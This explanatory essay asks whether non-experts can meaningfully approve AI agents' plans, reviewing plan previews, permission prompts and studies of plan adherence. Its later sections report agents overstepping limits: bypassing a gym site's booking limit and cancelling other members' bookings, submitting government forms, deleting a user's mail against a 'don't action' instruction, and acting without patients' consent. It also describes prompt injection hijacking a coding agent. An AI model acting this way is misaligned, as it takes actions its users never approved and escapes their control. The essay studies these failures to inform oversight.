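# Can a non-expert judge an AI agent's plan before the agent carries it out?

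## What is a user judging when an agent shows its plan?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a goal. It can run commands on a computer, click through web pages, edit files, send email and, in some products, spend money. A chatbot's mistake usually results in a bad paragraph, but the same mistake by an agent may result in a deleted file, a leaked password or an unintended payment, as Chen, Liu and colleagues point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software.

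Many makers of AI agents have the agent show the steps it plans to take, or stop before a particular action, so that the user can approve or refuse. They present this approval as a safeguard. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, the page that launched the company's always-on personal agents in September 2026, lists "Action review and approvals" under the heading "You're always in control".

How much protection a user's approval gives depends partly on who the user is. In December 2026 OpenAI opened Dots to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers, and *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests, among other uses, asking a dot to help build a website for a side business. Many people who want that help couldn't build the site themselves, and they are poorly placed to judge whether the agent's plan is safe.

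### The loop, and where the plan sits in it

An agent works in a loop. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, says the model evaluates the user's prompt, calls tools, receives the results, and repeats until the task is complete.

A user with a full laptop might ask an agent to free up space by moving old photos to an online storage account. The agent lists the folders, copies a first batch of photos, checks that the copy worked, and copies the next batch. Halfway through, the storage account fills up. The agent now has to choose whether to stop and ask, compress the photos, or delete an old backup in the account to make room. Neither the user nor the agent had any reason to think about that backup when the task began.

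An agent's trajectory is the record of every action it takes and every result it observes during a run. A plan is a forecast of that trajectory, and the agent writes it when it has the least information.

Chen and colleagues put the loop into a formula that makes the plan's position clear. They write an agent as a policy

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t, o_t, g, c)$$

which gives the probability of each possible action $a_t$ at step $t$. That probability depends on the user's goal $g$, the constraints $c$, what the agent can currently observe $o_t$, and an internal state $h_t$ that it updates as it goes. There is no separate symbol for a plan. In the simplest kind of agent the plan is part of $h_t$, next to everything else the agent has read and done since, and it affects the next action only as much as the model happens to weigh it. The observations are also incomplete. Windows change while the agent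 works, some permission requests appear only after it has formed a plan, and the state of a tool may become visible only once the agent has used it. So even a careful agent with no tendency to wander would sometimes have to leave its plan.

In December 2025 the programmer Armin Ronacher examined Claude Code's plan mode, a setting in which the agent proposes changes before making them, and published his findings in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* The plan was a text file with no further structure. Recurring prompts reminded the agent that it was in a read-only phase, but it still had the tools for writing files, and Ronacher could find no enforcement beyond the prompting. Once planning ended, the agent read the file and started working from it. The agent was instructed to write a plan short enough to scan quickly and detailed enough to execute, with the recommended approach and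 none of the alternatives. A user reading such a plan doesn't learn what the agent considered and rejected, or what it might fall back on if the recommended approach fails.

The product has changed since then. Anthropic writes in its November 2026 documentation that edits stay blocked until the user approves the plan, except in certain sessions where the user has made it possible to turn off all permission checks. The block protects the user while they read. After approval, the plan is again text in the model's context, the material the model takes into account when it produces its next output. Researchers have to measure whether the agent's later actions match that text.

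### Before, during and after the run

Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, sort what a user needs to know by when they need it. Before a run, the user needs to know what the agent can do and what it is about to do. During the run, they need to know what it is doing. Afterwards, they need to know whether it reached the goal and what else it changed. The controls in current products can be grouped into the same three stages.

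A **plan preview** is the list of intended steps that an agent shows before it starts. Claude Code's plan mode ends in one. The user can answer that Claude should go ahead in "auto mode", that it should go ahead but let the user approve each edit, or that it should keep planning. Either form of yes does two jobs: it accepts the plan, and it sets how much the agent may do from then on without asking. If the user picks auto mode, a second AI model takes over most of the checking. According to Anthropic, this model blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, that target unfamiliar infrastructure, or that seem to come from hostile text the agent has read. Those are sensible things to block, but none of them is the question of whether the step was in the plan. Someone who thinks they have approved five steps has approved a way of working, with the five steps as its stated purpose. (It's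 also possible to approve by accident. Shift+Tab normally switches between modes, but at this prompt it accepts the plan.)

A **permission prompt** asks about one specific action just before the agent carries it out. In OpenAI's example for Dots, the agent notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Few such decisions are easier, because there is only one action and the user knows what they bought. Prompts can also cover problems that a preview can't, such as the old backup that became an issue halfway through the photo job.

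An agent may ask for review because a fixed rule written by the user or an administrator requires it, or the model's own judgement may determine when it asks. In its documentation for Copilot Studio, a tool for building business agents, Microsoft says that review requests in the preview version of its human supervision feature come from "probabilistic AI model behavior". The agent may fail to ask when a person would want it to pause, and Microsoft tells customers not to treat the requests as a fail-safe. Default settings also affect how often users are asked. Anthropic now starts interactive Claude Code sessions in auto mode, so a user who never changes the settings will see few prompts of any kind.

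**Live watching** means following the agent while it works and being able to interrupt it. ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product, works in a virtual browser that the user can take over, and OpenAI advises users to stop a task immediately if something seems suspicious. The user sees what the agent actually does, which is more useful than a forecast. But they have to stay at the screen and recognise trouble quickly enough to prevent it, even though a click that confirms a deletion looks much like any other.

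With **review afterwards**, the user lets the agent work and then checks the result. Claude Code's "accept edits" mode suits people who want to review changes after the agent makes them, for instance with *git diff*, a command that lists changes line by line. In this mode the agent can also delete files inside the project folder without asking, and *git diff* won't show the deletion of a file that *git* never tracked. Reviewing afterwards also won't undo an email the agent has already sent.

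### Who counts as a non-expert

OpenAI said it built an automatic reviewer for its coding agent Codex partly because users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, due to lack of expertise, fatigue, or both. These are separate problems, since rest may help a tired expert but won't teach a beginner what a command does.

A non-expert here is a user who lacks the knowledge to carry out or check the task unaided. This depends on the task, so the same person may be able to judge the television refund but not the website.

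Judging a plan takes two kinds of knowledge, and people often have one without the other. In the photo example, suppose the plan reads "copy photos to the online account, confirm the copies, delete the originals from the laptop". If the photo folder syncs with the online account, deleting the photos on the laptop may delete them online as well. Someone who knows how syncing works will question the last step, but someone who doesn't will probably find the plan reassuring because it includes a check.

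Knowledge of agents is separate from knowledge of the task, and a specialist in the task may have none. An experienced bookkeeper could tell Claude Code in conversation not to upload anything until she has looked at it, and assume that the instruction will hold. In auto mode, the reviewing model treats such an instruction as a reason to block matching actions. However, Anthropic warns that these boundaries "are not stored as rules". The reviewing model re-reads them from the conversation each time, so a boundary can disappear if the software shortens a long conversation and drops the message that contained it. For a hard guarantee, the user has to write a "deny rule" in the settings. Experience in bookkeeping wouldn't teach her this. Conversely, an AI engineer who asks an agent to do her taxes knows how instructions get lost but can't tell which entries on the form can't be undone.

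Even a non-expert knows what they wanted the agent to do. Bansal and colleagues argue that users must be able to check the agent's understanding of their goals as well as its plans and actions. If the agent proposes to move every photo and the user meant only those from before 2020, the user can see the misunderstanding in the plan and correct it without technical knowledge. This is a good reason to show plans to everyone. It is also a reason to be careful about what approval proves, since users click the same button whether they mean that the plan does what they asked or that it is a safe way to do it.

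### Three conditions for approval to protect anyone

Most steps in most plans need little scrutiny. The exceptions are consequential steps, which are hard to undo or affect money, private data, access rights or other people. OpenAI used a similar test when it set the rules for Operator, an earlier browser agent. It sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the harm. In its example of buying shoes, searching is harmless, but completing the purchase can leave the user with the wrong pair, so OpenAI required safeguards for that step.

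For an approved plan to protect the user against a harmful step of this kind, three things have to hold:

1. The plan discloses the step.
2. The person notices it and judges it rightly.
3. The agent stays within what the person approved.

Plan faithfulness is how well a plan describes what will happen. It combines two conditions about the agent that are easy to confuse. Plan adherence is the degree to which the agent carries out the steps it stated. Plan disclosure is the degree to which the plan states the consequential actions the agent goes on to take. For example, an agent might plan to copy a user's photos, confirm the copies and delete the originals. If it does all of this but also wipes the old backup to make room, it has perfect adherence and poor disclosure. A user who checks the finished work only against the plan will find every step done and can miss the deleted backup.

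An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions combine. Suppose 100 runs each contain one harmful step. In 60 of them the step appears in the plan, and in the other 40 the agent adds it later. The user catches 30% of the harmful steps that appear in plans, and we assume for now that the agent always respects a refusal. The user then stops 60 × 0.30 = 18 runs, and the other 82 do harm. In 42 of those 82, the user approved a plan that included the harmful step.

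| Invented scenario | Runs with the step in the plan | Share the reviewer catches | Runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 30% | 18 |
| Better reviewer | 60 | 60% | 36 |
| Perfect reviewer | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| Fuller plan | 90 | 30% | 27 |
| Fuller plan and better reviewer | 90 | 60% | 54 |

From this starting point, doubling the reviewer's skill does more than making the plan 50% more complete. But even the best reviewer can stop only 60 of the 100 runs, because the other 40 plans contain nothing to object to. Only fuller disclosure can raise that limit, and probably not all the way to 100, since some harmful steps respond to events that nobody could have foreseen when the agent wrote the plan.

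The row for the fuller plan is also somewhat optimistic. It is correct only if the reviewer catches the same share of a longer list and the newly disclosed steps are no harder to understand than the old ones. If the extra length lowers the catch rate from 30% to 20%, the reviewer stops 90 × 0.20 = 18 runs, the same number as before. A maker could therefore triple the detail in its plans and truthfully report that they disclose far more, without making users any safer.

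The last condition is that the agent respects refusals, which the example has so far assumed. Suppose the reviewer removes the harmful step in those 18 runs and approves the rest of the plan, but in 3 of them the agent takes the step anyway, perhaps because the correction dropped out of a long conversation. Approval has then prevented harm in 15 runs out of 100. In general, the number is 100 × (share disclosed) × (share caught) × (share of refusals respected), so a low value for any of the three shares lowers the result. The user has some influence over the share caught, but the other two depend mostly on whoever built the agent.

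A plan that has passed review may also be only slightly safer than one nobody read. Suppose the 100 harmful runs are mixed with 900 harmless ones, and the reviewer who stops 18 of the harmful runs never rejects a sound plan. The reviewer then approves 982 runs, and 82 of them, a little over 8%, do harm. If the reviewer had approved everything unread, 10% would have done harm. A user who relaxes after approving a plan, and stops watching the run or checking the result, could easily end up worse off than with no review.

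## How closely do agents follow the plans they state?

Researchers who compare agents' plans with their actions find departures in every setting they have tried. In studies from 2026, the share of runs that followed the plan ranges from 12% to 99%, and much of that spread comes from the different rules researchers use to count departures.

Measuring plan adherence requires the plan, the trajectory and a way to match them. Matching is the hard part. For example, a plan might include the step "confirm the copies" while the trajectory contains a command that lists file sizes, and a person or program has to decide whether that command counts as the confirmation.

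In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) had another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the trajectories of web research agents and grade from 0 to 3 how closely the agents had followed their plans. On 59 test trajectories, its grades matched a human annotator's 86% of the time once the researchers merged the two middle grades, and they were fairly stable across repeated runs. The model was less reliable about individual errors. It caught 89% of the adherence errors that human annotators had recorded, but only 52% of the adherence errors it flagged were ones the annotators had also put in that category. Jia and colleagues think the true figure is higher, because the annotators had missed some real errors. The annotators rated 52 of the 65 adherence errors in the test set as high-impact.

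The other option is to write fixed rules that assign each action to a step of the plan, and a formula that scores how closely the actions match the plan. The same trajectory then always gets the same score, and anyone can inspect the rules. But the rules cover only behaviour their author anticipated. Two large studies from 2026 take this approach but define adherence very differently.

### One plan, four models

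Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 trajectories of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model open files, edit code and run commands. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. SWE-agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that its developers wrote, contains a plan with four phases:

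- **Navigation:** find and read the relevant files.
- **Reproduction:** write a test that fails because of the bug.
- **Patch:** edit the code.
- **Validation:** test the repaired code.

The researchers' software assigns every action to a phase. For example, a new test counts as reproduction if the agent hasn't yet edited the application, and as validation if it has. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the software's labels, and the three sets of labels agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

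The score has three parts. In slightly simplified notation, let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan, $m$ their number, and $S$ the set of phases that appear in the trajectory. Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that the agent performed at least once:

$$PPC = \frac{|\Phi \cap S|}{|\Phi|}$$

Order compliance is the share of phases in the right relative order:

$$POC = \frac{\mathrm{LIS}(i_1, \ldots, i_m)}{m}$$

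Here $i_k$ is the point in the trajectory at which the agent first performs phase $k$ of the plan. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which means the largest number of phases one can keep so that the ones that remain are in the planned order. Phase fidelity falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention:

$$PPF = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup S|}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

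$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

In one of the published trajectories, the agent began by writing and running tests at step 1. It first looked through the code at step 5, edited it at step 8 and validated the result at step 10. The plan put looking through the code before testing, so in plan order the first occurrences are 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, so order compliance is 3/4. The agent performed every phase, and if it did nothing outside the plan, its overall score is $(1 \times 3/4 \times 1)^{1/3}$, or about 0.91, even though it didn't fix the bug.

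In another trajectory, the agent went straight from navigation to the patch and submitted it without any testing. Phase compliance is 1/2. Order compliance is also 1/2, because only two of the four phases are present and in order. If the agent did nothing else, the score is $(1/2 \times 1/2 \times 1)^{1/3}$, or about 0.63. That is rather high for an agent that skipped half its plan, which matters when interpreting the averages.

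Liu and colleagues tested four models under eight plan settings: the standard plan, no plan, and six variations. The table shows results for the variation that added a summary of changes at the end. Its first three columns of scores cover the bugs the agent solved. Adding the summary left overall adherence nearly unchanged for every model except DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Phases performed | Order | Fidelity | Overall, solved bugs | Overall, unsolved bugs |
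|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small, a small model specialised in coding, did almost everything in order but often also ran the project's existing tests, which the standard plan doesn't mention. DeepSeek-V3 did little outside the plan but skipped or reordered phases. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing easy bugs and to follow the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest, partly because it had trouble calling its tools in 413 runs with the added summary step. Its score therefore reflects tool-calling failures as well as departures from the plan.

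Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded more often when they followed the plan. For DeepSeek-V3, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. GPT-5 mini succeeded slightly less often when it followed the plan, probably because it keeps to the plan on the hard bugs that it then fails to fix.

A model may also score high because it would have taken the same steps without the plan. When the researchers removed the plan, Devstral-small still went through mostly the same four phases in the same order. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, however, so it did have some influence.

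A plan that conflicts with the model's habits is a better test. In one variation, the researchers told the agent to patch the code first and write the reproduction test afterwards. Devstral-small kept writing the test first, and its order score on solved bugs was only 0.75. In another, they deleted the reproduction phase from the plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often performed it anyway, though less consistently than with no plan. Devstral-small's fidelity on solved bugs was 0.53.

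These variations most closely resemble a user reading a plan, moving or crossing out a step, and approving the rest. They suggest that the agent may well do the crossed-out step anyway. However, the researchers only left the step out of the text, and an explicit instruction not to do it might work better.

Repeating the plan helped a little. When the researchers put it back into the prompt every five steps, DeepSeek-V3's adherence rose to 0.85 on solved bugs and 0.83 on unsolved ones. The other three models' adherence stayed about the same, but all four models solved more bugs.

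The researchers then tested the models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose designers tried to avoid code that models had seen in training. The models solved almost none of its 266 Python tasks, so the comparison uses the 31 that at least one model had solved with the standard plan. Adherence was 13% lower on average than on SWE-bench Verified. The two DeepSeek models spent much of their effort going back and forth between reading and editing code without reaching validation. Thirty-one tasks is a small sample, and leaving out the tasks that no model solved may have made adherence look better than it would on the full set.

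Liu and colleagues suggest four reasons why agents depart from their plans. Training may have given each model its own workflow, which competes with the plan. The plan may lose influence as the record of the run grows. Some models may have memorised the benchmark's tasks or solutions. Training may also have favoured short-term rewards, as the researchers suspect it did for DeepSeek-R1. They describe these causes as speculative, and their experiments only partly separate one cause from another.

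They also warn against maximising adherence. An agent can help its user by abandoning a bad step. Without a plan, each model solved between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to solve with one. Much of this was luck, and the number fell to between 4 and 16 when counting only bugs where repeated runs gave consistent results. In those cases the plan did harm by telling the agent to reproduce the bug first. The agent wrote a faulty test, then spent the run trying to satisfy it.

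### Plans that the agent writes itself

SWE-agent's developers wrote a single plan for all bugs, whereas an agent writes a plan preview for the task at hand. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested plans of this second kind in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* In their basic setup, the model chose one of four planning styles, wrote a plan, and then worked in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing the result. The only thing holding the agent to the plan was its text, which stayed in the model's context. When Armin Ronacher examined Claude Code, he found that it treated its plans in much the same way.

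The researchers used three mid-sized open models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks came from four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores), Mind2Web and WebArena (both made up of tasks on websites).

To check whether an agent followed its plan, a program removes the parts of the plan that don't describe an action, then tries to match each remaining step to something the agent did. The run passes only if every step has a match and the matches are in the planned order; otherwise it gets no credit. Extra actions between steps don't count against the agent.

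In one published example, the plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent did all of this and made one extra trip because the mug was on a second countertop. That run passes under the rule, but it would have failed if the agent had found the mug already clean and sensibly skipped the washing.

The table shows the percentage of runs that passed, as a range across the three models.

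| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0–1.2 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 | 4.2–11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 | 0–3.6 |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 | 5.4–32.5 |

The 22–45% range in the paper's abstract leaves out WebArena and doesn't fit Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The text reports 66–69% for WebArena, but in the table Qwen passes in only 42.2% of runs. Some figures for long plans are based on few runs.

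Longer plans did much worse, but an all-or-nothing rule, which counts a plan as followed only if the agent carries out every step, would produce some of that decline by itself. Suppose an agent carries out each step with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then carries out all $n$ steps of a plan with probability $p^n$. If $p$ is 0.9, it fully follows 59% of five-step plans and 35% of ten-step plans.

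This simple model fits Gemma's results well on Mind2Web. Gemma passed on 24.8% of plans with 4–5 steps. Using the middle of each range, a constant chance per step predicts a pass rate of about 13% for plans with 6–7 steps, and Gemma passed on 13.4%. The model fails badly on ALFWorld, where it predicts 36% for the longer plans but Gemma passed on 4.8%. Either long plans are harder to follow there for some reason beyond the added steps, or agents write longer plans for harder tasks.

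On ALFWorld, agents also rarely followed plans with subgoals, keeping to 1–11% of them, compared with 30–49% of plans that were simple sequences. But the plans with subgoals were about twice as long, so it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from their structure.

A more basic problem with these percentages is that whether a whole run followed its plan is often debatable, even for someone who has both in front of them and plenty of time. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on only 71 (kappa = 0.35). The program agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. Assigning a single action to one of four phases, as Liu and colleagues did, is easy by comparison.

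Oota and colleagues also built four executors, programs that impose the plan's structure on the agent. One takes it through a fixed list of steps, for instance, and another splits the task into subgoals and hands them out one by one. Task success rose, in some cases by a lot:

| Benchmark, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Plan as text only | Executor for the style the model chose | Best single executor |
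|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48% | 72% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36% | 42% | 44% |
| WebArena | 47% | 46% | 58% |

The last column overstates the method's performance, because the researchers could identify the best executor only after trying all four. The models' own choices of planning style worked no better than the same choices shuffled among the tasks. On ALFWorld and WebArena, the best executor for this model tries several candidate plans, each from a fresh start, and keeps the most promising run. The extra attempts explain only part of its advantage on ALFWorld, since three ordinary runs with the same selection method reached 53%. But simulations allow fresh starts that real tasks don't, since an agent can't, for example, send a customer three versions of an email and then keep only the one that went best.

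Executors made to follow a plan's structure also did not always finish the plan. The executor with a fixed list of steps completed the whole list in 54–73% of ALFWorld tasks, but in only about 1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, where the budget of 24 steps was often too small. The executor that replans after each step completed every plan on ALFWorld, probably because it can revise the remaining steps. A user who approved its first plan might not recognise the one it finishes.

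The researchers also had an AI model grade the ALFWorld plans without seeing how the runs went. The grades were almost unrelated to success (correlations of at most 0.18 in either direction). In the basic setup, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's plans averaged 2.84 out of 3, but it completed fewer than half the tasks.

### The leading models of 2026

None of the models in these two studies was among the strongest available in 2026, and it would be reasonable to expect the strongest to follow their plans more closely. The closest evidence comes from *CivBench* (Tudor, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), in which agents played the strategy game *Civilization VI* in April 2026 and kept a diary with concrete plans for the next 5–10 turns. The researchers gave full credit for each commitment the agents carried out and half credit for a partial attempt.

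Within ten turns, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48%, GPT-5.4 scored 63% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66%, but these differences are too uncertain to rank the models. The combined score rose from 41% after five turns to 58% after ten and 63% after twenty. After twenty turns, the agents still had not carried out 27.5% of their commitments at all, including "Found second city" and "Check victory progress".

These numbers come from only 142 commitments in 13 games. A smaller Claude model did the labelling, though it agreed with a human on 92 of 100 cases. A larger problem, which Tudor and colleagues acknowledge, is that the score can't distinguish forgetting a plan from changing it for good reason. For example, a player who planned to build a library should drop that plan on seeing an army approach.

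In the same games, the agents' instructions advised them to check every 20 turns how close each player was to winning, but they checked every 30 to 75 turns. They lost 20 games in which a check would have given at least 20 turns' warning. In 8 of those, they never checked during the final 20 turns.

*BABA-Bench* (2026) covers newer models, but it measures something related: whether agents follow rules that someone else set, rather than their own stated plans. Its agents, which act on behalf of patients, reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases but broke a rule in 36% of its completed runs, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Across all models, the share of completed runs with a violation rose from 11% on light cases to 45% on hard ones. The most common violation was acting without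 a necessary permission, usually the patient's consent.

So the stronger models also skip procedures and fail to do things they said they would do, at least in these settings. We don't yet know how often they depart from a plan that a user has read and approved.

### What a score means for someone who approved the plan

No user approved a plan in any of these experiments. Liu and colleagues put a plan in the system prompt that was so general that an agent could follow it perfectly while editing any file. Oota and colleagues used plans that the agents wrote, but nobody reviewed them. Approval might affect how closely agents follow a plan, for instance if developers train their models to treat approved plans as binding. There is also little evidence from everyday use. Some open-source projects now keep agents' plans alongside their code, and *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic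 AI Coding Tools* (2026) lists the effect of those files on the resulting work as the most pressing open question.

The choice of threshold can reverse a result. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave four open models written business procedures in 15,475 trials. They counted a run as adherent if the agent used at least half of the expected tools, in any order. By that standard, adherence was 76–95% when the whole procedure was in the prompt and 95–99% when software released it one step at a time. When they required every expected tool, adherence was lower with step-by-step release for two of the models, falling from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5.

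A correct result doesn't prove that the agent followed the procedure. On one task, vetting business customers, Schabert and Peters found that 31–49% of the models' correct answers came from runs in which the agent used none of the prescribed verification tools. A user who checks only the answer would have no reason to suspect this.

Adherence scores are only loosely related to harm, as the photo plan (copy, confirm, delete the originals) shows. The table applies both scoring rules to five invented runs.

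| What the agent did | Score by the formula of Liu and colleagues | Check by Oota and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Copied, confirmed, deleted the originals | 1.00 | Pass |
| Found the photos already online, confirmed them, deleted the originals | 0.76 | Fail |
| Copied, deleted the originals without confirming | 0.76 | Fail |
| Copied, deleted the originals, then tried to confirm | 0.87 | Fail |
| Copied, confirmed, deleted the originals, then wiped an old backup | 0.91 | Pass |

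The second run is harmless and the third could permanently lose the photos, but they get the same results. The fourth run scores higher than the second, even though the agent checks the copies too late to do anything about a bad one. Both rules treat all steps alike, but a user would care far more about the confirmation than about the other steps.

Of the four departures, the last run does the most damage that couldn't be foreseen from the plan, yet it gets the best results on both measures. The strict check allows extra actions, so the run passes. The formula deducts a little because the run includes a kind of work that wasn't in the plan, and it would deduct nothing if its rules put both deletions in the same phase.

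Phase fidelity is the only part of either measure that comes close to measuring disclosure. When Liu and colleagues added running the existing tests to the plan, fidelity was 1.00 for all four models. This suggests that running those tests was the only unplanned work the software had been counting. If an agent had deleted something that the plan didn't mention, the score would probably have stayed the same.

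## Why do agents depart from an approved plan?

An agent may depart from an approved plan because it learns something that makes the plan wrong, works around a step that fails, loses track of the plan or the user's limits, obeys text in a file or web page, or assumes that the user has permitted more than they have. The cause matters to someone approving a plan because a careful reader could foresee some of these departures but not others. Adherence scores count departures but don't identify their causes.

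### Surprises and blocked steps

In the photo job, the online storage account fills up halfway through. The agent can no longer follow the plan, so it has to do something the user didn't approve. A careful reader could have foreseen this by comparing the size of the photo folder with the free space in the account. Other problems are harder to foresee. For example, a website may have changed how it works while its help pages still describe the old way, so even an expert who checks the plan against those pages will think it correct.

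Readers who foresee the problem may still not foresee what the agent will do about it, since a plan often leaves out the fallbacks.

An agent may also get around an obstacle in a way the user would have refused. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to bypass limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one case Claude submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It describes most of the cases as "persistence",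 meaning Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026) reports that the security company Aikido reproduced this kind of behaviour on a copy of a gym's booking site. The site let members book up to seven days ahead, but only the web page enforced the limit, not the server. Claude Opus 4.6 got past the limit in 9 of 10 runs, and twice it went on to cancel another member's confirmed booking. A gym member who knew about the limit could predict that booking a class further ahead would fail, but would need knowledge of agents and of the site's security flaws to predict the cancellations.

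*BABA-Bench*, in which agents act on behalf of patients, suggests that agents don't break rules to save effort. Among runs that reached every required outcome, those that broke a rule took 80 steps, compared with 56 for those that didn't. Part of this gap could reflect harder cases, but among runs of the same model on the same case, the rule-breaking run was still 6 steps longer on average.

### When the plan or a limit drops out

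In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting mail. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), which quotes Yue's posts about the incident, says the agent kept going after she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to stop it.

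The likely explanation is that the real inbox was much bigger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, and the instruction to wait seems to have been lost when the software shortened the conversation. When Yue later asked the agent if it remembered her instruction, it answered that it did and that it had violated the instruction. Its answer is weak evidence of what was in its context while it was deleting mail, because her question had just supplied the instruction again.

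A plan to "review the inbox and suggest emails to delete" would look the same whether or not the agent was going to lose track of the word "suggest". The only warning was that the new inbox was far bigger than the one Yue had tested. Yue's job is to study how AI systems go wrong, but she still missed this warning and called her oversight a "rookie mistake".

A plan might also lose influence while its text is still in the context. Mehta and Datta (*Plans Fade Fast*, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-70B on 80 simulated household chores from ALFWorld. Before the agent's second action, they asked it to write a step-by-step plan, which stayed in its context for the rest of the run. They then replayed the run to the model without the plan or the request for it, but kept every other thought, action and observation.

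At each step, they compared the model's hidden states in the two versions. A hidden state is a list of numbers that the model computes internally on the way to its next output. They measured the difference as

$$1 - \cos(\mathbf{h}_A, \mathbf{h}_B)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_A$ is the hidden state with the plan in the context and $\mathbf{h}_B$ the hidden state without it. The result is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Averaged over 15 of the model's layers, the difference was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. In a smaller Llama model it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

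The two versions may become more similar after the first action because the plan is already shaping the run. By the second action, the version without the plan contains a thought and an action that the agent produced when it could see the plan. A thought such as "I'll take the mug so that I can wash it" restates much of that plan. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model stops using its plan after a single action.

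Mehta and Datta list several missing controls. The version without the plan is also shorter, and its text sits in different positions. Either difference could change the hidden states. To isolate the effect of the plan's content, researchers would have to replace the plan with filler of the same length, shuffle its steps, reword it or delete parts of it. To test forgetting, they would have to show the model the plan in both versions and later remove it from one. The pattern also didn't hold in an exploratory test with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, where the difference grew over the run.

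In a separate test, they actually removed old messages. Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history, but in only 22.0% when it kept just its standing instructions and the four latest messages. Keeping the plan as well didn't help (20.7%), and adding reminders of the plan made little difference (24.7%). They couldn't estimate the uncertainty in these figures because they hadn't kept task-by-task records. Still, the large drop makes sense, because an agent that has its plan but no record of what it has done can't tell which step comes next.

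Repeatedly putting the plan back into the context also didn't help on 30 other ALFWorld tasks, although all four models that Liu and colleagues tested fixed more bugs with such reminders. Both experiments measured success, but neither tested whether an agent keeps following an instruction such as Yue's "don't action" throughout a long run.

Forgetting can't explain every broken rule. In *BABA-Bench*, agents read the document on when to obtain consent in 76% of runs. When runs are compared within each model, agents acted without a necessary permission in 29% of the runs where they had read the document and 39% of those where they hadn't. Among runs that reached every required outcome but included such a violation, 35% had the first violation in the opening third, when less text had built up in the agent's context.

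### Text that redirects the agent

Agents read web pages, emails and files written by other people, and they may treat instructions in that text as if they came from the user. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an attacker plants such instructions deliberately. In *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, Constantin (2026) reports that a researcher who asked Claude Code to summarise a web page got it to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic responded that the behaviour was working as designed.

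An agent can depart from its plan because of text it reads while working, even if that text doesn't come from an attacker. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks in which the agent came across a request that the user hadn't authorised. When the request came from a family or household member, the agents acted on it 40.3% of the time, and the rate was similar for other senders.

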